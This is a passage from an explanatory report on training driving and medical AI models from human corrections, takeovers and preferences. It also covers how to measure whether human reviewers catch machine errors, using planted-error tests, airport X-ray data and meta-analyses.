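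These methods need the most caution when the data changes quickly. A detector trained in a desert may be confident and wrong in snow, so its errors aren't selected for people to label and its draft labels aren't useful. After a change of season, sensor or enemy equipment, people should first label a random sample of the new footage without seeing the model's labels. If the model's labels match theirs well enough, the team can go back to pre-labelling. If not, it should train the model on the new labels before using it to select footage or draft labels.

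## Training on corrections, takeovers and preferences

Unlike a model that outlines organs on scans, a model that drives a car affects its own next input, because every turn of the wheel changes where the car is and what its cameras show. Recordings of good human driving therefore leave gaps in what the model learns, and developers fill them by having people correct the model while it drives or compare its results afterwards.

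### Why copying recorded driving fails

In *behaviour cloning*, people drive while the car records its sensor data and the driver's actions, and engineers train a model to predict those actions from the data. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of returning from the edge. If the model steers slightly wrong, the car drifts towards the edge, where the model has little training data and is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

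Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Suppose a drive has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the model departs from the expert's action in a share ε of the situations that the expert meets. Then:

model's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the added cost could reach 100² × 0.01 = 100. That is the maximum possible over 100 steps, so the bound doesn't rule out a car that is wrong at every step. Suppose a car has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step. If it never recovers from the first one, it is off course for an average of 37 of the 100 steps, compared with one if it always recovers at once. Over 200 steps, these averages rise to 114 and two.

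A model that also trains on the situations it gets itself into can have a limit that grows only in proportion to the number of steps:

model's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + uTε + a constant

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert drives from then on. If u is 1, the middle term for the same drive is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1. The model may still make more than one mistake, because the proof doesn't give the size of the constant. The two error rates also differ, because ε in the linear bound covers situations that the learning models reached, where a 1% error rate is harder to achieve than in the middle of the lane.

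The linear bound helps only if the expert can recover from the model's mistakes. If a single action can cause a crash, u may be as large as T, and the bound becomes quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no method can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can ask the expert questions.

More recent theoretical papers reach different conclusions about how fast errors from copying grow. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that copying alone can keep this growth linear in the number of steps. Their proof requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, a model that can represent the expert's rule exactly, and one rule for all steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025)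 argues that such results suit choices from a fixed list better than continuous control, such as steering. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors in continuous control can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that look harmless.

These are worst cases and don't predict how a particular car will drive. When Foster and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot, whose movements are continuous, its performance relative to the expert did not worsen on longer walks. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning* also proves that copying avoids compounding error if the expert's data is varied enough, which is a good reason to record drivers recovering from the edge of the lane.

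### DAgger: labelling the model's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") to collect exactly those missing situations:

1. The expert drives, and engineers train a first model on the recording.
2. The model drives. In early rounds the expert may control a random share of the steps, so that the car spends less time in situations that a better model would never reach.
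3. For every situation the car met, the expert gives the action he or she would have taken.
4. Engineers add these labels to all the earlier data and retrain the model.
5. The team repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the version that performs best in validation.

If the first model drifts to the edge of the lane, the second is trained on labels that show how to steer back. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. Their proof of the linear bound assumes a strongly convex loss function, which neural networks generally don't have, so the bound is a reason to try DAgger on a modern driving model but doesn't guarantee how well it will perform.

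### HG-DAgger: the driver decides when to take over

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains why DAgger is awkward for human experts. People steer by feeling how the car responds. If the model has control, turning the wheel has no effect, and if control switches at random, the car seems to respond late. Drivers may then overcorrect, and the overcorrections become training labels. DAgger also lets a half-trained model drive a real car, which is a safety risk.

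In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the model drives until a person judges that the car has entered an unsafe situation. The person takes full control, steers back to safety, and then returns control to the model. Only the person's actions during these recoveries become new labels.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. All the models started from 10,000 human actions and went through five more rounds of training. In the final test, the behaviour-cloning model hit one obstacle and left the road six times, the DAgger model hit one obstacle and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger model had no collisions and stayed on the road. But the two models that failed had driven only about a kilometre each, and Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for further tests.

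The takeovers also helped to show when the model was likely to fail. The driving model consisted of several networks, and the researchers used the disagreement between them to measure its uncertainty. They set a threshold at the average uncertainty during the last quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, the model crashed about 12 times as often when it started in situations where its uncertainty was above this threshold as when it started in situations below it. The researchers suggested that a car could hand control to a more cautious program when uncertainty rose above the threshold.

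### Learning from the absence of a takeover

HG-DAgger doesn't train on stretches where the model drives and the supervisor does nothing, although that inaction suggests the driving was acceptable. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes Sirius, a robot-learning method that treats takeovers as evidence of how far the person trusts the robot and weights the recorded experience accordingly.

*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes H-DSAC, a method that learns from both takeovers and uninterrupted driving. When a person takes over, the software gives the person's action a value of +1 and the model's chosen action a value of −1. Other steps have no label, so the software estimates the value of each by multiplying the value of the next step by a discount. With a discount of 0.9, an action that leads straight to a −1 is worth −0.9, and the action before it −0.81. The model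 therefore learns to avoid the actions that lead up to a takeover as well as the final mistake. The full formula also rewards varied behaviour.

In the MetaDrive simulator, a person supervised training with a gaming steering wheel, and the researchers tested the finished models on ten new scenarios. They compared H-DSAC with other methods, including DSAC. DSAC uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries actions and adjusts to the rewards that follow. PVP is an earlier method that uses the same +1 and −1 values.

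| Driver or method | Training steps | Steps a person drove | Crashes in training | Crashes per test drive | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | – | 50,000 | 23 | 0.39 | 97% |
| DSAC, no human help | 1,000,000 | 0 | 7,440 | 0.47 | 77% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 34,900 | 56 | 2.10 | 30% |
| PVP | 50,000 | 15,700 | 34 | 0.65 | 80% |
| H-DSAC | 50,000 | 14,800 | 32 | 0.31 | 83% |

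(For the person, the crashes are those during the 50,000 recorded steps.)

With human help, H-DSAC crashed far less than DSAC during training, partly because its training was 20 times shorter. Per step, it crashed about a twelfth as often. H-DSAC also completed more drives than PVP, but the gap is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The difference in crashes per test drive is clearer.

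The team then trained a small unmanned vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University, among pedestrians and cyclists. Li and colleagues say training took about two hours, although 100,000 steps at ten per second take 2 hours and 47 minutes. By step 80,000 the vehicle could complete its route without a takeover, and it later managed a second route. For the campus tests, they report the takeover rate but no count of crashes or near misses.

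The software can't distinguish a supervisor who has stopped paying attention from one who approves, because neither intervenes, so a near miss that nobody noticed brings no penalty. The risk grows as the car improves and needs less help. Bainbridge's sources found that people could watch a quiet display attentively for only half an hour, and the campus training lasted far longer.

### Bradley-Terry: learning from comparisons

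People can often tell which of two results is better even if they couldn't produce either. A passenger who can't drive can still prefer one way of merging into traffic. To learn from such choices, researchers usually give each result a score and use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 1 point more than B, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0. With no gap the probability is 50%, and with a gap of 2 it is 88%.

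The scores aren't known in advance, so engineers train a *reward model*, a network that scores results, so that the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices people made. The penalty for each pair is −ln(probability of the person's choice). If the network scores A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31 if the person preferred A and 1.31 if they preferred B. In the second case, training narrows or reverses the gap.

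The next step is to tune the *policy*, the model that drives or answers. The policy produces many results, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring results more likely. Engineers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original policy, because the reward model's scores are unreliable for results unlike those that people compared. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected results.

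For driving, a pair can be two planned paths through the same scene, such as two of the paths that Waymo's raters scored. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents TrajHF, which tunes a path-generating model to match human driving styles. TrajHF scored 93.95 on NavSim, a test of planned paths' safety, progress and comfort in which other road users don't react to the car. A high score doesn't show that passengers like the driving style. *DriveDPO* (2025) objects that TrajHF concentrates on style without explicitly considering safety, though TrajHF's developers say their method maintains safety constraints. DriveDPO builds its pairs using simulated safety scores and similarity to human driving, so no person has to compare the paths.

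Comparisons can also improve the simulators in which developers test such models. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation* (2023) describes a traffic model tuned on people's judgements of which simulated traffic looks more realistic. Traffic that looks realistic to a viewer may still differ from real traffic, for example in how a cyclist reacts to a braking car.

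Developers of medical language models apply the same procedure to pairs or rankings of answers. Zhongjing, a Chinese medical model from 2023, was trained this way on rankings by people with medical training. But doctors disagree, as they did on many HealthBench criteria. If 73% of doctors prefer answer A, each doctor may be slightly unsure, or about a quarter may firmly believe that A is wrong. The formula gives a gap of 1 in both cases, and the tuned model favours the majority's answer. The rankings also show what doctors approve of when they read an answer, which may differ from what helps a patient.

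### Takeovers that come late or for no clear reason

Copying a takeover makes sense only if the person did the right thing at the right time. A driver who brakes hard for a pedestrian may have waited to see whether the car would react, and a model trained on the recording would then learn to brake late too.

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to repair such recordings. They used 11,162 takeovers from production cars in three Chinese cities. For moments in the six seconds before each takeover, software built a set of alternative paths. Some were the person's correction shifted earlier by up to 2.5 seconds, and others were variations on the paths the model had planned. A scoring network ranked the alternatives. If one scored clearly higher than the recorded path, it became the new training target. This happened for about a third of these moments.

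The researchers tested the retrained models in 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers:

| Model | Scenes completed successfully |
|---|---|
| The model already in the cars | 70.9% |
| After copying the recorded takeovers | 75.3% |
| After training on the revised paths | 81.6% |

Copying helped overall but made the model slightly worse at handling cars that cut in. Moving the corrections earlier, without the random variations on the model's own paths, gave a success rate of only 73.2% in a nearly identical set of scenes, and some of the moved corrections left the road. In the simulation, other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so a road test could give a different result.

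Ren and colleagues also found a problem with turning takeovers into pairs, with the person's path as preferred and the model's plan as rejected. The car never finished carrying out the model's plan, so nobody knows how it would have ended. The researchers instead marked the recorded path before a takeover as undesirable, without naming a better one. This gave a success rate of 81.4%, compared with 76.3% for a version trained on pairs.

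Many takeovers have nothing to do with danger. American Press' *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (2021) covers research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on drivers with a hands-free system. Control passed between driver and system about ten times per drive, mostly because drivers preferred to drive themselves. A method that scores every overridden action −1 would teach the car to avoid safe manoeuvres. RLIF, another method that *UniIntervene++* describes, penalises only the start of a takeover and doesn't assume that the person's correction was nearly ideal. This protects the model from clumsy corrections, but it still penalises the car when a takeover was unnecessary.

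People also differ in how early they intervene and how well they drive. *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that human guidance improved the training of a driving model without requiring any particular expertise, but a model trained this way can still learn average drivers' habits. *ROVE* (2026), which concerns humanoid robots, treats interventions as data of mixed quality. It cites work on robot hands in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover caused sudden jumps, so the first instants of a correction can be its worst part. *Q-Advantage Integrated Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) relies on imperfect human driving mainly early in training and lets the model explore more later. It reports 14% better performance than an earlier human-guided method.

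A carmaker could measure the variation by showing several drivers the same approach in a simulator and recording when each one takes over. If one driver intervenes where nine others don't, that takeover probably reflects personal taste. Asking drivers for a short reason after each takeover would also help separate discomfort from danger.

### Interactive segmentation

A clinician correcting an outline on a scan has more time than a driver and sees the effect of each correction immediately. In *interactive segmentation*, a neural network draws a first outline of an organ such as the liver. If the outline spills into the stomach, the clinician draws a stroke over the stomach to mark it as outside. The network then uses the scan, the current outline and the stroke to draw a new outline. The clinician adds strokes until the result is acceptable. One stroke can correct a whole region, including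 on neighbouring slices, whereas redrawing the edge by hand has to be done slice by slice. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* describes a related approach to 3D scans in which an expert annotates only a few key slices.

Developers usually train such a network with a simulated clinician. Software compares the current outline with the reference standard and places a stroke in the largest area of error. This is inexpensive, but the simulated clinician always finds the largest error, which a tired radiologist may miss. Developers should therefore also test the program with real clinicians and count the strokes and minutes they need.

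In most of these programs, the strokes change the outline but not the network's weights, so the network improves only if the developer retrains it on the corrected outlines.

### Learning treatment from patient records

A program that recommends drug doses can't learn by trial and error on patients, the way a driving model can crash thousands of times in a simulator. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* describes how researchers instead apply reinforcement learning to past records, for example to learn what doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs to give for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians can demonstrate treatments, comment on the program's recommendations or rank the outcomes of different treatment policies.

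Records show only the results of the treatments doctors chose, which is the same problem as judging a manoeuvre that nobody drove. Suppose 1,000 patients had similar symptoms and doctors gave only five of them a high dose. If all five survived, compared with 80% of the others, the program may recommend the high dose. Yet even if the true survival rate with that dose were only 70%, all five would survive about one time in six. Doctors also give stronger treatment to sicker patients, which can make a helpful drug look harmful. Clinicians can reject obviously dangerous recommendations, but only a trial with patients can show whether an unusual one is better than normal care.

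### Corrections in military systems

Armed forces publish little about training on operators' corrections. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped fund HG-DAgger, but the experiment involved a passenger car. Public information about Maven mainly concerns soldiers' comments to engineers.

An officer's rejection of a proposed target would be harder to learn from than a takeover. The officer may have rejected it because the software misclassified a tractor as a launcher, because civilians were nearby or because another target mattered more. Only the first reason means the detector was wrong, so a military team that trains a detector on rejections needs to record the reason for each one. Kelly and colleagues also warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the human expert can't quickly recognise an unsafe situation and react. A driver can see the cyclist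 ahead, but an officer may have little information beyond the imagery the software has already misclassified.

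## Testing whether a human check catches the machine's errors

A person who checks a machine's outputs removes some errors but adds others by overturning outputs that were right. An organisation can calculate whether the check does more good than harm by measuring three rates.

### The arithmetic of a check

Let e be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the person catches and corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the person wrongly overturns. Then:

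final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose a machine handles 10,000 cases and gets 2%, or 200, wrong. A human reviewer catches 60% of these errors, leaving 80, but also overturns 1% of the 9,800 correct outputs, adding 98. The total falls from 200 to 178. If the reviewer overturns 2% of the correct outputs instead, the total rises to 276, which is more than with no check at all.

| Machine's errors | c | w | Errors missed | Errors added | Final errors |
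|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60% | 1% | 80 | 98 | 178 |
| 200 | 60% | 2% | 80 | 196 | 276 |
| 50 | 60% | 1% | 20 | about 100 | about 120 |

The check reduces the number of errors only if w is below ec/(1 − e), which is about 1.2% in the first two rows. This limit falls as the machine improves. In the last row, an update has cut the machine's error rate to 0.5%, and a person who works as well as before more than doubles the number of errors.

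Errors usually differ in how much harm they do, which a simple count ignores. In the second row, the person removes 120 errors and adds 196, so the check is still worthwhile if the removed errors are on average more than about 1.6 times as harmful as the added ones. In breast screening, a missed cancer usually does far more harm than an unnecessary recall, so a radiologist can help patients while raising the total number of errors.

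The catch rate must be measured on cases that the machine got wrong. A radiologist who finds 85% of all cancers when reading alone probably won't find 85% of the cancers that the software missed, because a faint tumour is hard for both to see. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that people and machines may fail together because they rely on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. Radiologists may not allow for this overlap. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading.

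### Rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice

In the formula, c measures how often people reject wrong advice and replace it with the right answer, and 1 − w measures how often they accept right advice. Both are needed because a reader who accepts everything has a perfect 1 − w but catches no errors. Improving one can worsen the other. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate made people less likely to follow wrong advice but more likely to reject right advice.

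People checking an AI's advice can accept wrong advice or reject right advice, but many experiments don't measure both errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Thirteen measured how often people accepted wrong advice, and only eight measured how often they rejected right advice. Twenty also used questionnaires or other subjective measures, but people's trust in a system doesn't show whether they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

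A newer pair of measures requires people to give their own answer before they see the machine's:

- *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their right answer when the machine's is wrong.
- *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the machine's right answer when their own was wrong.

These measures leave out cases where the person and the machine agreed from the start, because agreement doesn't show whether the person judged the advice well. But they also leave out errors that both made. Suppose the machine is wrong on 100 cases, and the person's first answer is right on 70 of them. If the person keeps 56 of those 70 answers and corrects none of the other 30, relative self-reliance is 80%, but the check catches only 56% of the machine's errors. An organisation therefore also needs c.

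How often people accept the machine's answers is also a poor measure of whether they catch its errors. Suppose software answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right, and two readers each accept 800 of its answers and reverse the other 200. If one reader accepts exactly the right ones, all 1,000 final answers are right. If the other accepts answers at random, she can expect to keep 640 right answers and correct 40 wrong ones, so only 680 are right, fewer than the software got right alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates losses caused by relying on the machine too much or too little from those caused by failing to tell cases apart.

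### Study designs, from weakest to strongest

**Log review** takes little extra work because most systems already record overrides. But a log doesn't show which overrides were right, or how many accepted outputs were wrong. In the first row of the table above, the person makes 218 overrides, of which 120 are correct. A person who catches only 10% of the errors and overturns 2% of the correct outputs makes almost the same number, 216, but leaves 376 errors instead of 178.

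**Reader studies** use cases with known answers to compare people's decisions with and without AI, but the comparison is often flawed. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases without and then with a language model's help, on the same day and without access to textbooks. Some of any improvement could come from considering each case twice. A better design has half the doctors start with the AI and leaves several weeks between the two readings. Even then, if the machine is wrong 2% of the time, a study with 40 cases will contain fewer than one machine error on average, which is too few to measure c.

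Researchers solve that problem with **planted errors**, which are wrong outputs inserted to count how many the checkers catch. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

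The drop doesn't show how well the radiologists would have read those mammograms without a suggestion. Wrong suggestions were also far more common than they should be in a product used in a hospital, and readers may behave differently when errors are rare.

The mix of planted errors can also largely determine the result. In the experiment on emissions figures, people caught most errors that looked like typing mistakes but missed most of those that required applying the annotation rules. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review the papers. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, where he had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Although he tested AI reviewers, the result is a good reason to test people on missing findings as well as wrong ones.

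**Simulation** tests the whole job, including time pressure and interruptions. A driving simulator can reproduce a failure too dangerous to stage on a road, and a military exercise can include decoys whose positions the organisers know. However, participants know that nobody will be hurt, and they usually expect something to go wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. The article also says that correct advice made a correct decision ten times as probable, though this may refer to the odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.

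**Randomised trials in use** give the best evidence on actual results, because chance decides which patients, shifts or vehicles get the check. Measuring the effect of the check requires a group in which the machine acts alone, which is often unethical or illegal. A trial that compares a doctor using AI with a doctor working alone tests the value of the AI, not of the check. Such a trial may also depend on the checkers to find the errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the AI's responses, a figure that excludes any they overlooked.

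Trials also need many cases when errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1.78%, as in the first row of the table, a trial would need about 60,000 cases in each group. Scoring the same outputs before and after a person checks them needs far fewer cases, but doesn't show what happens to the patient or passenger afterwards.

### Planted errors in everyday work: airport X-rays

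For years, airports have tested security screeners during routine work by adding fake threats to X-rays of passengers' bags. Software inserts stored images of bombs, guns and knives, and records whether the screener notices them. It then reveals the planted image, and the screener inspects the bag again without it. This tests how well people find threats themselves, not how well they correct a machine, but it shows what planting errors in routine work involves.

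Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. They asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining.

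The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability rises when a test becomes k times as long:

new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises its reliability to 2 × 0.7 / 1.7, or 0.82. This formula matched the airport's data well, but reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 images in the first half-year and 189 in the last. By then most screeners found nearly all the images, so their scores hardly differed. They may have become more skilled or just learned to recognise the stock images, and it is impossible to tell which from the data.

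Screeners' scores on planted images predicted how well they found real objects. In almost 1,200 covert tests, people tried to smuggle prohibited items through security in their bags. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. But screeners found a smaller share of real items than of planted images, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a screener would catch 90% of real threats.

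Planting errors also changes how well people catch them. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and this airport's software added a threat to 2.9% of bags partly to counter that effect. Radiologists may therefore catch more errors while a hospital plants them at a similar rate. That benefits patients, but the hospital can't assume the same catch rate once the planting stops.

The airport's data also lacked false alarms, so the airport could measure the equivalent of c but not w. Buser and colleagues suggest using complete stored images of bags, some with threats and some without. A hospital can do the same with old scans by mixing wrong AI outputs with right ones.

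### What pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of this research, combined 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put different tests on one scale, the summary used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

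| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in tasks of creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where people alone did better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where AI alone did better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

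AI therefore helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain in creative tasks is based on 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between that gain and the loss in decision tasks is statistically significant.

Two tasks from one study show that people's skill relative to the AI matters. In classifying photographs of birds, AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right only 55% of the time and the two together 69%. On the hotel reviews, people must have changed more of the AI's right answers to wrong ones than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

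The losses may have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the earlier pattern again in an almost entirely separate set of experiments with generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

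AI agents selected these papers and extracted their data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The 171 results are also a small share of the total, and experiments that test AI alone may differ from those that don't.

Such an average can't predict what happens in a particular clinic. In the 2024 analysis, nearly 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments. The experiments tested doctors, students and online workers on very different tasks, some involving bird photographs or hotel reviews.

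Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, criticise the way many such experiments judge people. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is likely has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. Researchers can call a decision flawed only if they told participants enough to work out the best choice, including how each outcome would be scored. Of 39 studies that reported shortcomings in people's decisions, only ten gave participants this information in at least one of their conditions. This omission weakens claims about why people did badly, but their answers were still less accurate than the machine's.

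Requiring a person and a machine together to outperform either alone is also a demanding standard. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and performing better together than either could alone. If a hospital is not allowed to let software diagnose patients by itself, a human check can be valuable without reaching the third level, although reaching it is desirable.

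### Which designs make a check better

Asking people to judge a case before they see the machine's answer should reduce anchoring. This is one form of "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they accept an answer. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the few methods that improved how people used advice. But each entry in their list comes from only one to three experiments, and 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices. Judging first also takes time, so it isn't possible for a driver who has two seconds to brake.

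Even experts can be misled by a machine's errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors made a diagnosis, saw a language model's answer and tried again. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempt was often no better or even worse. The size of this effect is very uncertain, with a 95% interval for the odds ratio from 6 to more than 5,000.

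The evidence for showing people the machine's confidence or reasons is weaker, though the practice is popular with developers. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither had a significant effect. *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from AI when it explained its answers, though experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. Biased answers affected the doctors in the blood-disease study just as much when they saw the model's reasoning. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, so developers should test whether it raises c or only reduces w.

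A second reader can catch more errors but can also introduce more. Suppose two people check every output independently, each with the rates from the first row of the table. If either can overturn an output, together they catch 84% of the machine's errors and wrongly overturn 1.99% of its correct outputs. That leaves 32 missed errors and 195 new ones, a total of 227, compared with 178 for one reader. If both must agree to overturn an output, they catch only 36% of the errors but wrongly overturn almost no correct outputs, and the total is 129. The rule for combining the readers therefore matters as much as their number. Letting either reader overturn an output may still be better where a missed error is much worse than a false alarm.

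These figures hold only if the readers' mistakes are unrelated, which requires at least that neither sees the other's decision first. Different readers can catch errors that others miss. Among Litvak's reviewers, the best AI system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the reviewers together caught 93. He didn't measure false alarms, which also accumulate when reviewers pool their findings.

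Limits on working time help less than limits on pace. European rules allow airport screeners to inspect X-rays for only 20 minutes at a stretch. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month field experiment in which 22 screeners could continue for up to an hour. The share of planted threats they found fell over time only when many bags arrived per minute, because the screeners then sped up. An earlier airport study that the paper cites found the same pattern. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, the share of planted threats they found fell from 94% at first to 87% after half an hour.

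The screeners in the field experiment could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average, so the result doesn't support compulsory hour-long shifts. It also comes from people who had a steady stream of bags to judge. Bainbridge's warning about attention applied to displays where very little happens, which is closer to a test driver's work.

### When the machine should defer to a person

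An organisation can use *deferral*, a rule by which the system passes some cases to a person and decides the rest, instead of having a person check everything. The evidence for dividing work this way is promising but limited. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. In *AutoAnalysis*, some division of labour was associated with better results.

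A sensible rule compares the expected cost of letting the machine decide with the expected cost of a check. Let p be the probability that the machine is wrong in this case, L the cost of an error that gets through, M the cost of wrongly overturning a correct output, and k the cost of the check itself. Then:

- cost if the machine decides = pL
- cost if a person checks = k + p(1 − c)L + (1 − p)wM

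The check is cheaper when:

p > (k + wM) / (cL + wM)

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a simple example of a reviewer checking a financial brief. At three minutes a line, a full check takes 27 minutes, while a missed error wastes 10 hours, or 600 minutes. If the check catches every error and adds none, it saves time on average when the probability of an error exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%.

A real reviewer is less reliable. If the person catches only 60% of errors, the threshold rises to 27/360, or 7.5%. If the person also overturns 1% of correct outputs, losing 600 minutes each time, it rises to (27 + 6) / (360 + 6), or about 9%. With a 6% chance of error, a perfect check would save more time than it takes, but this person's check would not.

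The rule works only if the machine's probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 5% of the outputs it rates as 5% likely to be wrong are wrong. As in active learning, a person finds the machine's confident errors only by checking a random sample, here of the cases it decided alone. The person also gets harder cases on average than before, so the organisation should measure c and w again on deferred cases.

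### A test protocol for a hospital, fleet operator or ministry

1. **Define errors and costs.** Before the test, write down what counts as a wrong output, how serious each kind is, and what result would lead to a change in the check.
2. **Draw a random sample of real outputs.** Include outputs that people accepted. Have experts establish the right answers without seeing the machine's output or the checker's decision. This sample gives e and w, and c if it contains enough errors.
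3. **Plant errors.** Use at least 100, based on mistakes that the system has really made, including omissions. Mix them with correct outputs, and make sure that nobody can act on a planted error.
4. **Test under normal conditions.** Use the usual staff, time limits and workload. On some cases, ask for the checker's own answer first, to find out whether seeing the machine's answer changes it.
5. **Record more than overrides.** *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which deals with software and research work, recommends logging the kind of review each output received, the defects and their severity, and how long each took to discover.
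6. **Calculate c and w separately.** Break them down by type of error and by workload, then compare the final cost of errors with that of the machine alone and, where possible, the person alone.
7. **Repeat the test** after a software update or a change in staffing, cases or working conditions.

Hospitals can insert old scans into the normal reading list if the software removes them before a report reaches a patient's record. Fleet operators can replay recorded questions to remote staff and test drivers' reactions in a simulator or on a closed track. Defence ministries can run an exercise in which the organisers know what every vehicle and building contains, so each proposed target has a right answer.

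Small samples can mislead. If people catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate probably lies between 50% and 70%. If they overturn ten of 1,000 correct outputs, the true rate of overturning correct outputs could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. In the 10,000-case example, the check reduces the number of errors only if that rate is below 1.2%, so even a test with 1,000 correct outputs wouldn't be enough to tell whether it does.

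## Clinicians checking AI outputs

The best evidence on clinicians who work with AI comes from breast screening, where a large randomised trial followed women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. Most tests of doctors checking language models are much smaller and use written cases instead of patients.

### MASAI: software that decides who needs a second reader

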